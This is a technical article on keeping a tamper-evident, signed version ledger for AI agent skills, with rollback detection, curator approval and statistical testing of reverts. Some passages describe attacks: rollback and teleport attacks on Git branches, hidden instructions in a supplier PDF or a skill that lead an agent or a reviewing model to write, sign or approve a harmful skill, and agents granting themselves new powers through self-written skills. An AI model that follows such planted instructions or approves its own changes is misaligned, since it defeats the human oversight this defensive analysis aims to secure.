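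The evolver's instructions require it to copy the current SKILL.md into a history folder, as v1.md, v2.md and so on, before it edits a skill. Next to each copy, it must write an evidence file that lists the sessions behind the change, the old version's score, the parts being kept and any open questions. It must also read the entire folder before making another change, so that it doesn't undo an earlier improvement or repeat a mistake. If the history of parse-invoice contained such a file for E3, the evolver would learn about the fifty test invoices before changing how parse-invoice reads numbers.

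In the evolver's prompt, this folder is called an "evolution ledger", but it consists of plain files that the evolver writes and could later rewrite. The server compares file hashes only to find out which files have changed. In one mode, the system rebuilds the workspace every round without carrying over the history folder. The snapshots also cover only SKILL.md. In parse-invoice, the code that reads numbers is in scripts/parse.py, so the history folder would not contain the working code from E3.

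In a six-day trial with eight simulated users, average scores rose by 6 to 12 points in the four reported task categories. Ma and colleagues did not compare the system with and without the history folder, so the folder's contribution is unknown. In the nightly results, the evolver offered new skill text 19 times across the four categories, and the system accepted it only six times. A record of accepted versions alone would omit the other 13. A ledger could include the rejected versions as entries that never become the head, so that a later agent can find the evidence against them.

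*SkillWiki* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a more formal process. Every change starts as a candidate, followed by a snapshot, a structured comparison with the old version, a review and a release. A provenance graph connects each skill with its versions, its source documents or task records, the skills it depends on, and its test and run results. This is much more than parent links record. A bookkeeper could use such a graph to find out which invoice led the agent to write E4.

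By default, SkillWiki's own agents propose, review and release changes, although a person can overrule them. The description of the process includes neither content hashes nor signatures, so the graph is only as reliable as whoever controls the database. The evaluation showed that the system turned 99 of 125 documents, scripts and other sources into skills, and it followed one skill from creation to retirement, but it did not test resistance to tampering.

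Old versions can also improve new ones. *VCE-Skill* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used the public histories of other people's skills to guide an agent's edits. It first compared 400 public changes with 400 that agents had made from their own experience, in each of two kinds of task. The agents had almost always edited instructions (372 of 400 changes in one kind of task and 379 of 400 in the other). The public changes involved scripts and other files more often, and some served purposes that none of the agents' changes did.

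VCE-Skill compares successive versions of each public skill and records what changed, where and why. It removes repository-specific details and condenses the rest into general lessons. Before an agent revises a skill, the system selects relevant lessons and combines them with the agent's own proposal. The lessons and the proposal start with equal weight. If an edit improves the score on a validation set, the source that contributed more to it gains weight for the next round; otherwise, that source loses weight.

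Chen and colleagues added this method to three existing systems, including SkillClaw, and tested each with four models on five benchmarks. The average score rose by 3.20 to 4.98 points in all 12 combinations of system and model, using about 10% more tokens than the best existing system. When they replaced the condensed lessons with raw differences between versions, the system scored worse than with no history at all, on all four models. A ledger that stores only the files and their hashes would therefore be a poor source of advice. The metadata has to include the reasons for each change, or someone has to reconstruct them.

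The researchers also tested skills developed with Qwen3.5-27B on three other models. On those models, skills that had used public histories scored 5.15 to 6.04 points higher than those that had not. On two of the three, the transferred skills did slightly better than skills developed on that model. This could mean the lessons are general, but differences of about a point could also be chance.

Someone could publish a skill with a misleading history in the hope that other people's agents will imitate it, a risk that these benchmarks do not measure. VCE-Skill labels each proposed edit as coming from public experience or from the agent's own, and uses the labels to adjust the weights. A ledger could keep such labels in its metadata, along with the digests of the public versions the agent consulted.

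| Record | What it contains | Protection against later changes |
|---|---|---|
| SkillClaw's history folder | Old copies of SKILL.md and an evidence file for each change | None. The agent writes plain files |
| SkillWiki's provenance graph | Versions, comparisons, reviews, sources and test results | None described |
| VCE-Skill's lessons | Condensed changes from public skills | None described |
| Rel(AI)Build's audit log | One line for each command that changes something | A hash of each line, with no link between lines |
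| Rel(AI)Build's lockfile | The installed files and their origins | A keyed digest that the user's other programs can forge |

A ledger can protect any of these records by including the record's digest in the entry's metadata. The evidence file for E3 could remain an ordinary text file, but the entry hash would reveal any later change to it.

### Whether ordinary Git is enough

A Git commit is much like a ledger entry. It contains the tree hash of the project, the hashes of one or more parent commits, the author, the date and a message, and Git identifies the commit by the hash of all this. Someone who has kept the hash of the latest commit can detect changes to its history in the way described for E5. A team that uses Git already has these parent links, so a separate ledger has to provide more than the links to be useful.

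Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *@skills*, argue for the simplest possible system. Under their protocol, a user refers to a skill by its path, and the agent reads it from there. Adding ":save" to the path copies the skill into the project's Git repository. The only additional record is a two-line file called .source, which identifies the source and revision the skill was copied from. There is no lockfile, and the team reviews changes with Git's usual comparison of old and new text. The researchers point out that AGENTS.md, a single file of instructions for agents, became popular because it was so easy to use, and that a more elaborate system will struggle to compete. Several of them work at SylphAI, which makes an agent that uses the protocol, so they have an interest in its adoption.

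Yin and colleagues also reject version pinning, because an old copy of a skill can stop working when the online service it uses changes. The objection is fair for skills that operate such a service. But ":save" still gives much of a pin's protection against hostile updates, because the saved copy changes only when someone edits it or saves it again. If a user refers to a skill on GitHub without saving it, the agent fetches the new text whenever the source has changed. They acknowledge that such text can contain hostile instructions and rely on people to review it.

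Git's main weakness as a ledger is how it records which commit is the head. A branch such as "main" is a small file containing the hash of one commit. Git moves the branch forward by writing a new hash into this file, but neither the parent links nor the commit signatures cover the file. Torres-Arias and colleagues showed that an attacker can change it with a text editor and leave every commit intact.

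Suppose "main" points to a commit with the corrected version of parse-invoice. In a rollback attack, an attacker replaces the hash in "main" with the hash of E2, which has the subtotal fault. An agent that downloads the skill for the first time then receives E2. Every hash is correct and any signature on E2 is valid, because E2 is a genuine version. In a teleport attack, the attacker points "main" to a commit on a different branch, such as an unfinished experiment. If an honest programmer then merges the experiment into their own work and uploads the result, their commit makes the experiment part of "main". The attacker can put the old pointer back and leave no trace.

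The attacks worked on a standard Git server, GitHub, GitLab and other hosting services. An attacker needs write access to the repository or control of the connection to it. In one demonstration, the researchers intercepted the traffic between GitHub and a programmer installing Django, a framework for building websites. They replaced one pointer file with another, which made the installer fetch a version with a known weakness.

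A program can detect many of these attacks if it records the last commit it accepted and requires the next one to descend from it. *Building a Secure Software Supply Chain with GNU Guix* (2022) reports that the update command of Guix, a system for installing software, detects both rollback and teleport attacks. The command can still miss an attack that directs the user to a genuine branch other than the intended one. A new user has no earlier commit to compare with.

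Torres-Arias and colleagues proposed a signed log, stored in the repository, in which programmers record where the branches point whenever they upload or download changes. It works with existing hosting services and took up less space than push certificates, a little-used Git feature for signing a branch pointer during an upload. The scheme assumes that the attacker has no programmer's signing key.

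Commit hashes have a subtler problem when commits are signed. Git stores the signature inside the commit, so the commit hash covers it. *Git Hash Chain Malleability* (2026) shows that an attacker without the signing key can rewrite a signed commit so that it has the same content and a valid signature but a different hash. If the accounts department blocked E4 by its commit hash, someone could upload the same faulty version again under an unblocked hash. The attack is limited because every later commit would need a new parent link, which would invalidate its signature. A skill ledger avoids the problem if it keeps signatures outside the entry hash and blocks faulty versions by their content hashes.

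Git's parent links also describe the whole repository, while a user of parse-invoice wants the history of one skill. If an agent creates book-foreign-invoice from two existing skills, Git records a commit that adds some files. Someone can mention the two sources in the commit message, but Git doesn't require it. An agent with full access to the repository can also rewrite the history with ordinary Git commands that replace commits and overwrite a branch on a server.

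For one person with a private skill library, Git is probably enough, as long as the agent regularly uploads its commits to a server where it can't overwrite the branch. A dedicated ledger is worth the extra work when several people or agents share skills, or when somebody may later have to show which version was in use and why. Git can still store the files, and the ledger can be one more file in the repository. Its entry for each version would list the content hash, the parent versions, whichever skill they belong to, and the digests of the evidence. The curator would also sign each new head and send a copy to someone whose records the agent can't change.

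## Signatures: who vouches for a version

A signature shows that someone with a particular key vouched for a ledger entry. Hashes and parent links, even when correct, don't show who added it. In a skill ledger, the most important signature is the curator's. The curator is the person or service, separate from the agent, that approves a version for use.

### What the curator signs

If the curator signs only the content hash, which identifies the files, the signature is valid for any entry containing the same files. Suppose the curator approved E2 this way, before anyone noticed its subtotal fault. An intruder who can write to the ledger but has no key adds a sixth entry with E2's content hash, 0c77d1, and E5 as its parent, and copies the old signature next to it. The files match the content hash, the parent link is correct and the signature is valid. Agents that load this entry bring back the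 subtotal fault, and the ledger seems to show that the curator approved the reversion.

The trick fails if the curator signs the entry hash. The new entry would have a different hash, such as 58d2b7, and E2's signature is valid only for 62b8f0.

The signed message should also contain the name of the skill and the purpose of the signature. A test service may sign entry hashes too, and nobody should be able to present its signature as an approval. For E3, the curator would compute

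signature = Sign(curator's signing key, ("approve", "parse-invoice", d4071c)),

using the same encoding with lengths as for folders.

An approval like this never expires, so a rollback attack can exploit it. The curator must therefore also sign a statement identifying the head entry, and readers must check its sequence number.

Separate approvals don't show which skills an agent has installed together. Skills that are harmless alone can cause trouble in combination, a problem that Bhardwaj leaves to future work. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proposes a certificate for the whole set. It contains a SHA-256 digest of a list of every skill's name, version, hash and permissions. The agent has access only while its current list has the same digest, so adding or editing one skill cuts off access until someone issues a new certificate. This is strict for an agent that revises its skills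 every night. If a tool's source code is secret, the list can include only a hash of its public description, so the code could change without affecting the digest.

### Checking a signed entry

Before an agent loads a version of parse-invoice, a program outside the model should make these checks and stop at the first failure:

1. Recompute the tree hash from the files on disk and compare it with the content hash in the entry.
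2. Recompute the entry hash from the content hash, parent links, sequence number and metadata.
3. Check the curator's signature on the message that contains this entry hash.
4. Look up the key in a list of authorised keys. The list must allow this key to approve this skill.
5. Compare the sequence number with the highest one accepted so far for the skill, and reject a lower number. If the number is the same but the entry hash is different, someone has shown this reader two histories.

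Programmers can easily forget the fourth check, because the software reports "valid signature" without it. Anyone can generate a key pair and make a valid signature with it. The test service's key is genuine, but it should not be able to approve anything. The fifth check can't help with a first installation.

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) describes a loader with similar checks. The signature covers the skill's files and its manifest, which is a short description that includes a version number and the actions the skill may take. The loader rejects an older manifest once it has seen a newer one. Its list of authorised signers, called the trust root, also limits what each signer may vouch for. The loader locks this list at startup, before reading any outside text, so a malicious document that reaches the agent later can't get another key added.

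The loaded skills then stay fixed for the whole session. To edit one, the agent has to ask for approval, and the edited skill must be verified again before the next session. The agent that wrote E4 therefore could not have used it straight away. This delay is a real drawback for a self-evolving agent, but without it the agent could replace an approved skill with an unapproved one and keep the approval.

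### Author, tester and curator

A ledger can hold several signatures on one entry, and each should make a separate claim:

| Signer | Claim about E3 | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | "I made this version from E2." | Whether it works |
| Test service | "It read all fifty test invoices correctly." | How it handles other invoices, and whether it does anything else |
| Curator | "The department's agents may use it." | Whether the review missed something |

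The agent's signature is mainly useful for tracing a fault. The program that runs the language model, rather than the model itself, holds the key, and any other program with access to that key can sign in the agent's name. The signature therefore identifies the installation a version came from, which is enough to find the agent's other recent work.

The test service should sign the entry hash together with the test result, the digest of the test files and the name of the model. E4 had no such signed statement. If the department had required a signed result for all fifty invoices before approval, the test would have revealed the comma fault, provided at least one invoice had a total like 1,250.00.

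Curators also need to limit what they claim. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) warns marketplace operators against presenting scanned skills as vetted, because a scan can't support that claim. An approval of E3 could cite the test result and record whether a person read the code.

Metere builds such limits into the manifest, which gives every skill one of four verification levels. They determine when the agent must ask a person before doing something it can't undo, such as sending an email or making a payment:

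- At "unverified", the default, the agent must ask before every such action.
- At "declared", an authorised signer has examined the skill and vouches that it stays within its listed actions. The agent needs to ask only about actions outside the list.
- At "tested", the skill has also passed a test with agents that try to do damage.
- At "formal", a program has proved that the skill stays within the list.

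A skill with only a valid signature stays at the "unverified" level. Metere's reason for having levels is that people who have to approve every action soon approve without looking.

To pass the test for the third level, every file change in a skill's run must match one approved action in the log, and every action logged as carried out must match one file change. Metere tried this rule in 27,000 simulated runs, including 21,600 with a planted fault such as an unlogged write or an invented log record. The rule caught every fault and raised no false alarms. However, all the planted faults were of kinds that the rule catches by definition, so the result mostly confirms that the program applies the rule correctly.

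The rule compares only the type of action and its target, so, as Metere acknowledges, wrong content written to the right place passes. E4 makes this error when it enters 1.25 instead of 1,250 in the correct invoice record, so it could reach the "tested" level with the fault still present. The fifty invoices test something different, and a curator would need both results.

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) describes how a skill could reach the "formal" level. One program analyses the scripts without running them and works out every type of action they could take. Others restrict the model's tool calls to the declared list and search for sequences of calls that would break the rules. The skill carries the evidence in a signed bundle, which the user's computer checks again on loading, so the user doesn't have to trust whoever produced the proof. The proof covers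 only whether the skill's actions are permitted, so it wouldn't catch an error such as misreading a comma.

### Keeping the curator's key away from the agent

If the agent can use the curator's key, the curator's approval adds nothing to the agent's own signature. The agent that wrote E4 had seen it work on a German invoice and would have approved it. A hidden instruction in a supplier's PDF could also make the agent write a harmful version and sign it as the curator, and that signature would look the same as a careful reviewer's.

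Moving the key to a separate device or service does not solve this if the device or service signs whatever the agent submits. The agent can't copy the key, but it can still get any version approved. The signer has to apply checks that the agent can't satisfy alone. For example, it could sign only if the test service has signed a good result and a person has confirmed the entry hash on a screen the agent can't control.

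*RuntimeTickets* (2026) assumes that an attacker can write every byte of a skill and so influence the agent and any other model that reads it. Its design therefore keeps the signing keys outside the container (the closed-off environment where the agent runs) and the checking program out of the attacker's control. The assumption also matters for departments that want a second language model as curator. A separate key prevents the first agent from signing, but the curator still has to read the skill, and a hidden instruction in the text could lead it to approve. SkillWiki is exposed to this risk even if each agent has its own account, because Huang and colleagues let agents review and release skills by default.

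*AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system for agents, lets an agent draft a skill, its tests and its list of permissions in a low-trust area. The system then checks the draft for forbidden or undeclared actions and requires tests or other evidence. Only approved skills are signed and added to the library, and agents can call no others. This is meant to stop an agent from giving itself new powers by writing a skill that has them.

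Some software in everyday use is much less strict with skills that an agent writes for itself. MolTrust's *Hermes Agent's skill trust model is a four-repo allowlist* (2026) examines the source code of Hermes, a Nous Research agent that saves its own skills. Hermes scans every skill it installs from outside for dangerous patterns, but by default it doesn't scan the skills it writes itself. If the user turns that scan on, Hermes asks before keeping a skill rated dangerous and accepts all others.

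### Shared secrets, long-lived keys and login certificates

The simplest way to authenticate an approval is an HMAC, the keyed digest that Rel(AI)Build puts on its lockfile. The same secret key creates and checks the digest, so anyone who can check an approval can also forge one. If twenty agents verify the curator's approvals with a shared key, any of them can approve a skill, and an auditor can't tell who did it. An HMAC is adequate for a log that one trusted program writes and checks.

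With a key pair, the twenty agents need only the public key, which can't be used to forge signatures. But the curator has to keep the signing key secret for years, back it up, replace it when necessary and tell every reader about the replacement. Developers have struggled with this for decades, which is one reason many don't sign their software.

Identity-based signing replaces the long-lived key with a login. *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability* (Kalu, Tran and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. The signing program creates a new key pair for each signature. The curator logs in with an identity provider, such as Google or GitHub, which issues a token confirming who they are. The program sends this token and the new public key to a certificate authority, which returns a short-lived certificate linking the key to the curator's identity. The program then signs the skill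 and records the event in a public append-only log, after which it can discard the signing key.

The certificate will have expired by the time most people check the signature, so readers need the log to confirm that the signing took place while the certificate was valid. They must also check that the identity in the certificate matches the curator's, since anyone with a Google account can get a valid certificate in their own name.

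In Sigstore, the best-known system of this kind, the method is called "keyless", although each signature still uses a key. According to *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025), people made 46 million signatures with Sigstore in the 13 months after its public release in 2021, and the main package registries for Python, Java and JavaScript have adopted it.

Nobody has to guard a signing key for years, but the curator's account becomes as sensitive as that key would be. An agent working in the curator's logged-in browser may be able to obtain a token and sign. Readers also have to trust the identity provider and the certificate authority, since either could let someone impersonate the curator. The false certificate would appear in the public log, but someone would have to check the log to find it.

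Kalu and colleagues studied about 3,900 GitHub discussions, from 2021 to 2025, of problems in five identity-based signing systems. Complaints about command-line tools, the configuration of signing policies, and verification were especially common. These counts depend on how many people use a tool and report problems, so they don't measure how often the tool fails. But they suggest that the difficulty has moved from storing keys to specifying whose signature to accept.

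### How four designs work in practice

NVIDIA signs the agent skills it publishes. According to its *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, the company scans a skill's folder, deals with the findings, completes a "skill card" with the owner, dependencies and known risks, and then signs the exact folder it will publish. The signature is a separate file, skill.oms.sig, that covers everything else in the folder. It doesn't cover the version's place in the skill's history, so an older signed folder would pass the same check.

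By default, the check also fails if someone has added an unsigned file, and the documentation recommends keeping this default in production. But the sample commands in NVIDIA's announcement, which describes skill signing as an experiment, include an option to ignore unsigned files. Ignoring them can be dangerous for a skill with scripts. For example, if parse.py uses Python's standard csv module, an intruder could add a file called csv.py to the scripts folder. Python normally looks in the script's own folder first, so it would run the intruder's code while all the signed files still matched.

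Bernstein, a program for running coding agents, uses signed catalogue entries instead of signed folders. According to its *Skill catalog with signed manifest installs*, each entry contains the skill's name, version, source and SHA-256 content digest. The publisher signs the entry with Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme. Bernstein refuses to install a skill with a missing or invalid signature unless the user adds the option "--allow-unverified". The audit log then records that there was no signer. The log links its lines with an HMAC, a code computed with a secret key, so it protects only against tampering by people who don't have the key.

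Each catalogue entry also has a field called "verified", which the signature does not cover. Anyone who can edit the catalogue can set this field to "true" without invalidating the signature, so users should treat it as a label and rely on the signature check instead.

SkillLedger, an open-source toolset, uses Sigstore. A developer builds a skill into an archive, and the same source files always produce the same bytes. The developer signs the archive through a GitHub or Google login and publishes it. Before installation, the user's copy of SkillLedger checks the signature, a public log, a record of how the archive was built, and the user's policy, which can list accepted publishers. SkillLedger describes no links from one version of a skill to the previous one, so it would complement a version ledger rather than replace it.

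A single missing letter can make an identity check fail. The sample policy in SkillLedger's documentation accepts publishers whose addresses start with github.com/anthropic/, but Anthropic keeps its public skills under "anthropics". A user who copied the sample would reject Anthropic's signatures and accept those of whoever controls the "anthropic" account.

*SkillFab* (Xu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform where agents and people develop skills together. The paper follows one small skill, which detects a computer's operating system, from request to publication. A developer agent uploads two files to a Git repository, and the platform records a snapshot. A maintainer inspects the snapshot, approves it and certifies the skill as version 0.1.0. Ordinary SkillFab users, including agents, can submit skills but can't certify them.

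However, a SkillFab certification is a record in the platform's database, with no cryptographic signature. Someone who can edit the database could change the record of which files were approved or who the maintainer was. The published account of the example gives two identifiers for the uploaded commit, d27901f in the summary and 6aad2e in the list of steps. They may come from two runs of the demonstration. If the maintainer had signed the commit's digest, a reader could tell which one was certified.

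### Where the reader gets the public key

A public key is safe to publish, but a reader has to know whose key it is. Bernstein includes the publisher's key in the catalogue itself. An intruder who controls the catalogue can replace a skill, sign the new entry with their own key and replace the publisher's public key with the matching one. Every signature will then verify. Verification still detects tampering by a much weaker attacker, who can change an entry but not the key next to it.

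NVIDIA's instructions have a similar weakness. They tell users to download the company's root certificate from the GitHub repository that contains the skills, so someone who takes over the repository can replace both the certificate and the skills. NVIDIA also advises users to confirm that the certificate comes from the expected publisher, but users need a source outside the repository to do that.

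| Design | What the signature covers | Where the reader gets the key |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Every file in the folder | A certificate in the same repository |
| Bernstein | A catalogue entry with the content digest | A field in the same catalogue |
| SkillLedger | The built archive | A certificate for one signature, checked against Sigstore's authority and the user's list of publishers |
| SkillFab | Nothing | No key |

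Users of the first two designs can protect themselves by saving the key after the first download and rejecting any other key. This stops later replacements, but the first download remains a risk, and users need another way to learn about a genuine key change. Bernstein's audit log records the signer's key at each installation, so users could at least search it for unexplained changes.

The accounts department has an easier task because it knows its curator. An administrator can get the public key from the curator in person and install it on each computer together with the agent's software, in a place the agent can't write to. Bookkeepers can then download parse-invoice from any server.

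### When a signed skill is harmful

Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Agent Skill Security*, measured how well signature checks and other rules keep malicious skills out of a library. Their test system, SkillSec-Eval, used 327 harmless skills from a public marketplace and six types of attack. Three types left evidence in the package: a missing signature, files altered after signing, and an old, faulty version with a valid signature. The other three were in the meaning of the skill: requests for permissions it didn't need, a description that concealed what it did, and hidden instructions to the model.

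| Check | Malicious skills admitted | Harmless skills rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, including signature, hash and version checks | 52.9% | 0% |
| Language model | 42.9% | 20.0% |
| Both | 7.9% | 20.0% |

The rules admitted about half the malicious skills, and signature, hash and version checks could not detect half the attack types. If a publisher writes and signs a deceptive skill, the signature is valid and the bytes are exactly what the publisher intended. The language model, by contrast, was given the description, permissions and instructions but no signature or version number, so it could not recognise an altered file or an outdated version.

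The two checks therefore tend to catch different attacks. If they had missed attacks independently, about 23% would have passed both, but only a third as many did. However, the combined check also rejects a fifth of all harmless skills, which is a problem when attacks are rare. If 10 of 1,000 submissions were malicious, it would stop about 9 of them, along with 198 harmless ones. A person reviewing these rejections would find that more than nine in ten were mistakes, and might start overriding them without much thought.

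Updates were harder still. Badhe and Tiwari checked the publisher and the imported packages, and measured how much the meaning of the instructions had changed from the previous version. These checks caught 92.5% of malicious updates but rejected 37% of harmless ones. The attacks they missed added instructions that changed the overall meaning only slightly, and E4 would probably have passed too.

In SkillSec-Eval, the publisher signed each skill and could be the attacker, so the 52.9% is not the failure rate of a curated ledger. A curator would reject some of these skills, but only by reviewing them before signing. The experiment shows that this review has to cover a skill's meaning, and that automatic reviews of meaning make many mistakes.

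Signatures are designed to stop anyone without an authorised key from altering E3 and passing it off as approved, even if they can write to the ledger. They work against intruders in the storage, dishonest hosting companies and the agent itself, as long as none of them obtains the curator's key.

Signatures also let people hold a publisher responsible. MolTrust gives the example of xz-utils, a widely used compression program. Someone calling himself Jia Tan contributed useful work for about three years, became a maintainer and then added a backdoor. A verified identity would not have made him honest, and his record would have earned him a good reputation until the attack. But if people know who published a harmful version, they can withdraw trust from that publisher and warn everyone who relied on it. MolTrust sells identity services for agents and discloses this interest.

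Most faults in a skill library will be honest mistakes like E4, and signatures help find them. The curator's signature on E4 identifies the reviewer who approved it, and the missing test statement shows that the reviewer had only the agent's claim that it worked. The department can then list every other version the same reviewer approved without a test result, and test those first on the fifty invoices.

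## Reverting to an earlier good version

Parse-invoice has misread American totals since E4, and E5 has the same fault. E3 read all fifty test invoices correctly, so the department wants its agents to use E3's files again. The curator can either move the head back to E3 or add a new entry with the same files. Agents run the same code either way, but the two methods leave different histories.

### Moving the head or adding an entry

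To move the head, the curator signs a statement that names E3 as the version to use. No entry changes, but anyone who follows the parent links from the head now sees only E3, E2 and E1, with no sign that agents used E4 and E5 for weeks. If the agent makes its next version from E3, that version's parent link also skips E4 and E5, so someone could delete them without breaking a parent link. An auditor trying to find out why the department booked a 1,250-dollar invoice at 1.25 would find no version on this path that could have caused it.

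A revert avoids this by adding a sixth entry, E6:

| Part of the entry | E3 | E6 |
|---|---|---|
| Content hash | 91d6c8 | 91d6c8 |
| Parent link | 62b8f0 (E2) | 70ca46 (E5) |
| Sequence number | 3 | 6 |
| Metadata | Passed fifty test invoices | Revert to d4071c (E3), because E4 and E5 misread American totals |
| Entry hash | d4071c | c3d82e |

The content hash depends only on the files, which are identical, so it is the old one. The entry hash also depends on the other parts:

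- Entry hash of E3 = H(91d6c8, 62b8f0, 3, metadata of E3)
- Entry hash of E6 = H(91d6c8, 70ca46, 6, metadata of E6)

The digests differ because the inputs differ. E3's signature covers d4071c and is not valid for c3d82e, so the curator has to approve the revert separately. The parent links now run from E6 through E5 and E4 to E1, so the history includes both the fault and its correction.

As a side effect, a search for descendants of E4 will list E6 as a suspect, because E4 is in E6's lineage even though E6 contains none of E4's code. A program can clear E6 by checking that its content hash matches E3's.

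The stated reason helps the agent as well as auditors. Without it, the agent could get another German invoice next week, write the rule from E4 again and treat it as an improvement.

Going back to E3 also removes the sales-tax feature that the agent added in E5. Git's revert command instead reverses the changes of one commit and keeps the later ones. In parse-invoice, it would remove E4's number rule and keep the sales tax, but nobody has tested that combination. While wrong totals are going into the accounts, E3 is the safer choice, and the agent can add sales tax again in E7.

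### Telling a revert from a rollback attack

A rollback attack and a revert both deliver old files under a valid signature. An attacker who controls the download server could send E2 with its original signature. E6, which restores the files of E3, is a new entry signed by the curator, with a higher sequence number and a reason for going back. An attacker without the curator's key can't create such an entry.

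Suppose a computer last accepted E5 and has stored its number, 5, and its entry hash, 70ca46. When the server offers a new head, the installing program makes these checks outside the model:

1. Verify the curator's signatures on the new entry and on the statement that names it as the head.
2. Reject the entry if its sequence number is lower than the stored one.
3. Follow the parent links back from the new entry. Reject it if the path does not reach 70ca46.
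4. Look for its content hash among the earlier entries. If it is there, require the new entry to be marked as a revert, to name the entry it restores and to give a reason. The named entry must have the same content hash.
5. Check that the curator has not blocked this content hash.
6. Recompute the tree hash from the files, install them, and store the new number and entry hash.

| What the server offers | Result |
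|---|---|
| E2 with its original signature | Fails check 2, because 2 is lower than 5 |
| A forged entry 6 with E2's files | Fails check 1, because the curator did not sign it |
| E6 | Passes |

The fourth check mainly catches honest mistakes. An agent working from an outdated copy could submit E2's text as an ordinary improvement, and a busy curator might sign it. The program would stop because the content hash matches an old version and the entry states no reason for going back.

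Moving the head to E3 would fail the second check on every computer that had already accepted E5. The department would have to turn the check off, which would also let rollback attacks through. The curator could instead give the head statements their own sequence numbers, so that a newer statement could name E3. Computers could then distinguish the move from an attack, but the parent links would still leave out E4 and E5.

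The checks can't force a server to deliver E6. If an attacker withholds it, the computer stays on the faulty E5 unless the head statement has an expiry date.

### What counts as good

The last known good version is the latest one that passed a stated test and has not since been found faulty. For parse-invoice, that is E3. The only evidence for E4 was one German invoice, and nobody had tested E5 on the fifty invoices.

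Whether a version counts as good depends on what was tested. None of the fifty invoices was German, so the test did not cover German totals. E3 deletes every comma, which turns a German total of 1.250,00 into 1.25000, and it books 1.25. This is the opposite of the fault in E4. Restoring E3 still makes sense for a department with mostly American invoices, but the metadata of E6 should mention the German problem so that a person can handle those invoices for now. Both German and American totals should also go into the test set that E7 will have to pass.

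Even the best earlier version may be worse than no skill at all. *SkillRevise* (2026) reports results for 100 tasks that required several rounds of function calls. An agent completed 42 tasks without a skill, 23 with the first version of one, and 59 with a revised version. A department choosing a version to restore should therefore also test the agent without the skill. If none of the versions does better, the curator can withdraw the skill.

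### When results vary between runs

The 50 invoices test a script, which gives the same answer every time, but an agent's work is less predictable. Suppose the department also has 50 complete tasks, in which the agent finds an invoice in an email, loads the skill and books the total. The agent passes 46 (92%) with E3 and 38 (76%) with E4.

To judge whether chance could explain this gap, assume that the versions are equally good. The 16 failures would then fall at random among the 100 runs. Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible arrangements, gives a 5.4% probability of a split at least as uneven as 4 to 12 in either direction. A common approximation divides the gap by its standard error:

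z = (0.92 − 0.76) / √(0.84 × 0.16 × (1/50 + 1/50)) ≈ 2.18

This corresponds to a probability of 2.9%. The two results fall on either side of the usual 5% threshold, so relying on the threshold here would be unwise. The 95% confidence interval for the drop in success runs from about 2 to 30 percentage points.

Because both versions attempted the same tasks, the department can also compare them task by task. Only tasks with different results help decide which version is better. Suppose ten tasks succeeded only with E3 and two only with E4. If the versions were equally good, each of these 12 results would be equally likely to favor either one, and the probability of a split at least this uneven would be 3.9%. If eight tasks succeeded only with E3 and none only with E4, the probability would be 0.8%. A bookkeeper can also use the comparison to choose which tasks to look at. If all eight have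 American totals, the cause is probably in the number rule.

A single run of each task can mislead. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) took 52 tasks that an agent using GPT-5.5 had failed with an initial skill and reran them three times with the same skill. The agent passed an average of seven tasks per run and passed 11 at least once. A revision with no effect could therefore have seemed to fix several tasks. To distinguish lasting repairs from chance passes, the researchers also froze each finished skill and ran it three more times.

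The more versions a ledger holds, the more likely it is that at least one scored well by luck. Suppose 20 versions all have a true success rate of 84%. Each has an 8% chance of passing at least 46 of 50 tasks, so there is an 81% chance that at least one will. A department that restores the version with the highest score will often pick one that scored well only by luck.

Searching for bad versions carries a similar risk. With a 5% threshold, 20 independent comparisons of harmless versions produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time. Dividing the threshold by 20 keeps this risk below 5% but makes real faults harder to detect. A simpler precaution is to choose one candidate and test it again on tasks that weren't used to choose it.

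The department doesn't need strong evidence before reverting. Every day with a faulty version adds wrong bookings, and the ledger keeps E4, so it is easy to restore later if it turns out to be harmless. But a very sensitive rule would discard many improvements. Programmatic Skill Networks, which Li describes, undoes a restructuring if success on three recent tasks drops by more than 20%, so one failure is enough if the agent passed all three before. If the agent's true success rate is 92% after a harmless change, it would still fail at least one of the three tasks 22% of the time. The agent would also pass all three 44% of the time after a harmful change that lowered the rate to 76%.

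### Finding the first bad version

With only E4 and E5 under suspicion, one test of E4 is enough to find where the fault began. Suppose instead that the agent has added 64 versions since the last good one, and the newest is faulty. Binary search finds the first bad version by testing the middle of the range:

1. Test version 32. If it is bad, the first bad version is among 1 to 32. If it is good, the first bad version is among 33 to 64.
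2. Test the middle of the remaining range, and repeat until one version is left.

Each test halves the number of candidates, so six tests are enough to narrow 64 candidates to one (2⁶ = 64). Testing the versions one after another could take 63 tests.

The method assumes that the fault remains in every version after the one that introduced it. A revert breaks this assumption. The history of parse-invoice goes from good at E3 to bad at E4 and back to good at E6, so the search has to end at E5.

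Binary search also depends on reliable tests. After one wrong result, it discards the half that contains the answer and never returns to it. If each test is wrong 10% of the time, all six are right with probability 0.9⁶, or 53%. Repeating each test and going with the majority helps:

| Runs of each test | Total runs | Chance of finding the right version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 53% |
| 3 | 18 | 84% |
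| 5 | 30 | 95% |

Small declines in an agent's success rate take far more runs to trace. Suppose good versions pass 92% of tasks and bad ones 76%, as E3 and E4 did. The department runs 50 tasks with each version it tests, and calls the version bad if eight or more fail. This rule mislabels about 4% of good versions and 6% of bad ones. The six tests take 300 runs, and the search still ends at the right version only 68% to 76% of the time, depending on how many of the tested versions are bad. The department should then compare the version it found with its parent in fresh runs. If there is no difference, the search probably identified the wrong version.

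A test without noise is better when the fault allows one. For the comma fault, a program can give a version's script the text "1,250.00" and require the answer 1250.00. Six quick runs of this test would search 64 versions without a language model.

### How self-evolving agents keep or drop a revision

*Skill-V* tries to stop bad revisions before agents use them. Many of its skills have a rubric, a list of conditions that a program can check in the record of a run, such as required steps and forbidden actions. The rubric predicts whether the run succeeded. When a language model proposes a revision, the system applies the old and new rubrics to the same stored runs, whose outcomes it knows, and compares three measures:

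- The disagreement rate is the share of runs for which the prediction is wrong.
- The false-negative rate is the share of successful runs that the rubric rejects.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: successful runs that the rubric accepts and failed runs that it rejects.

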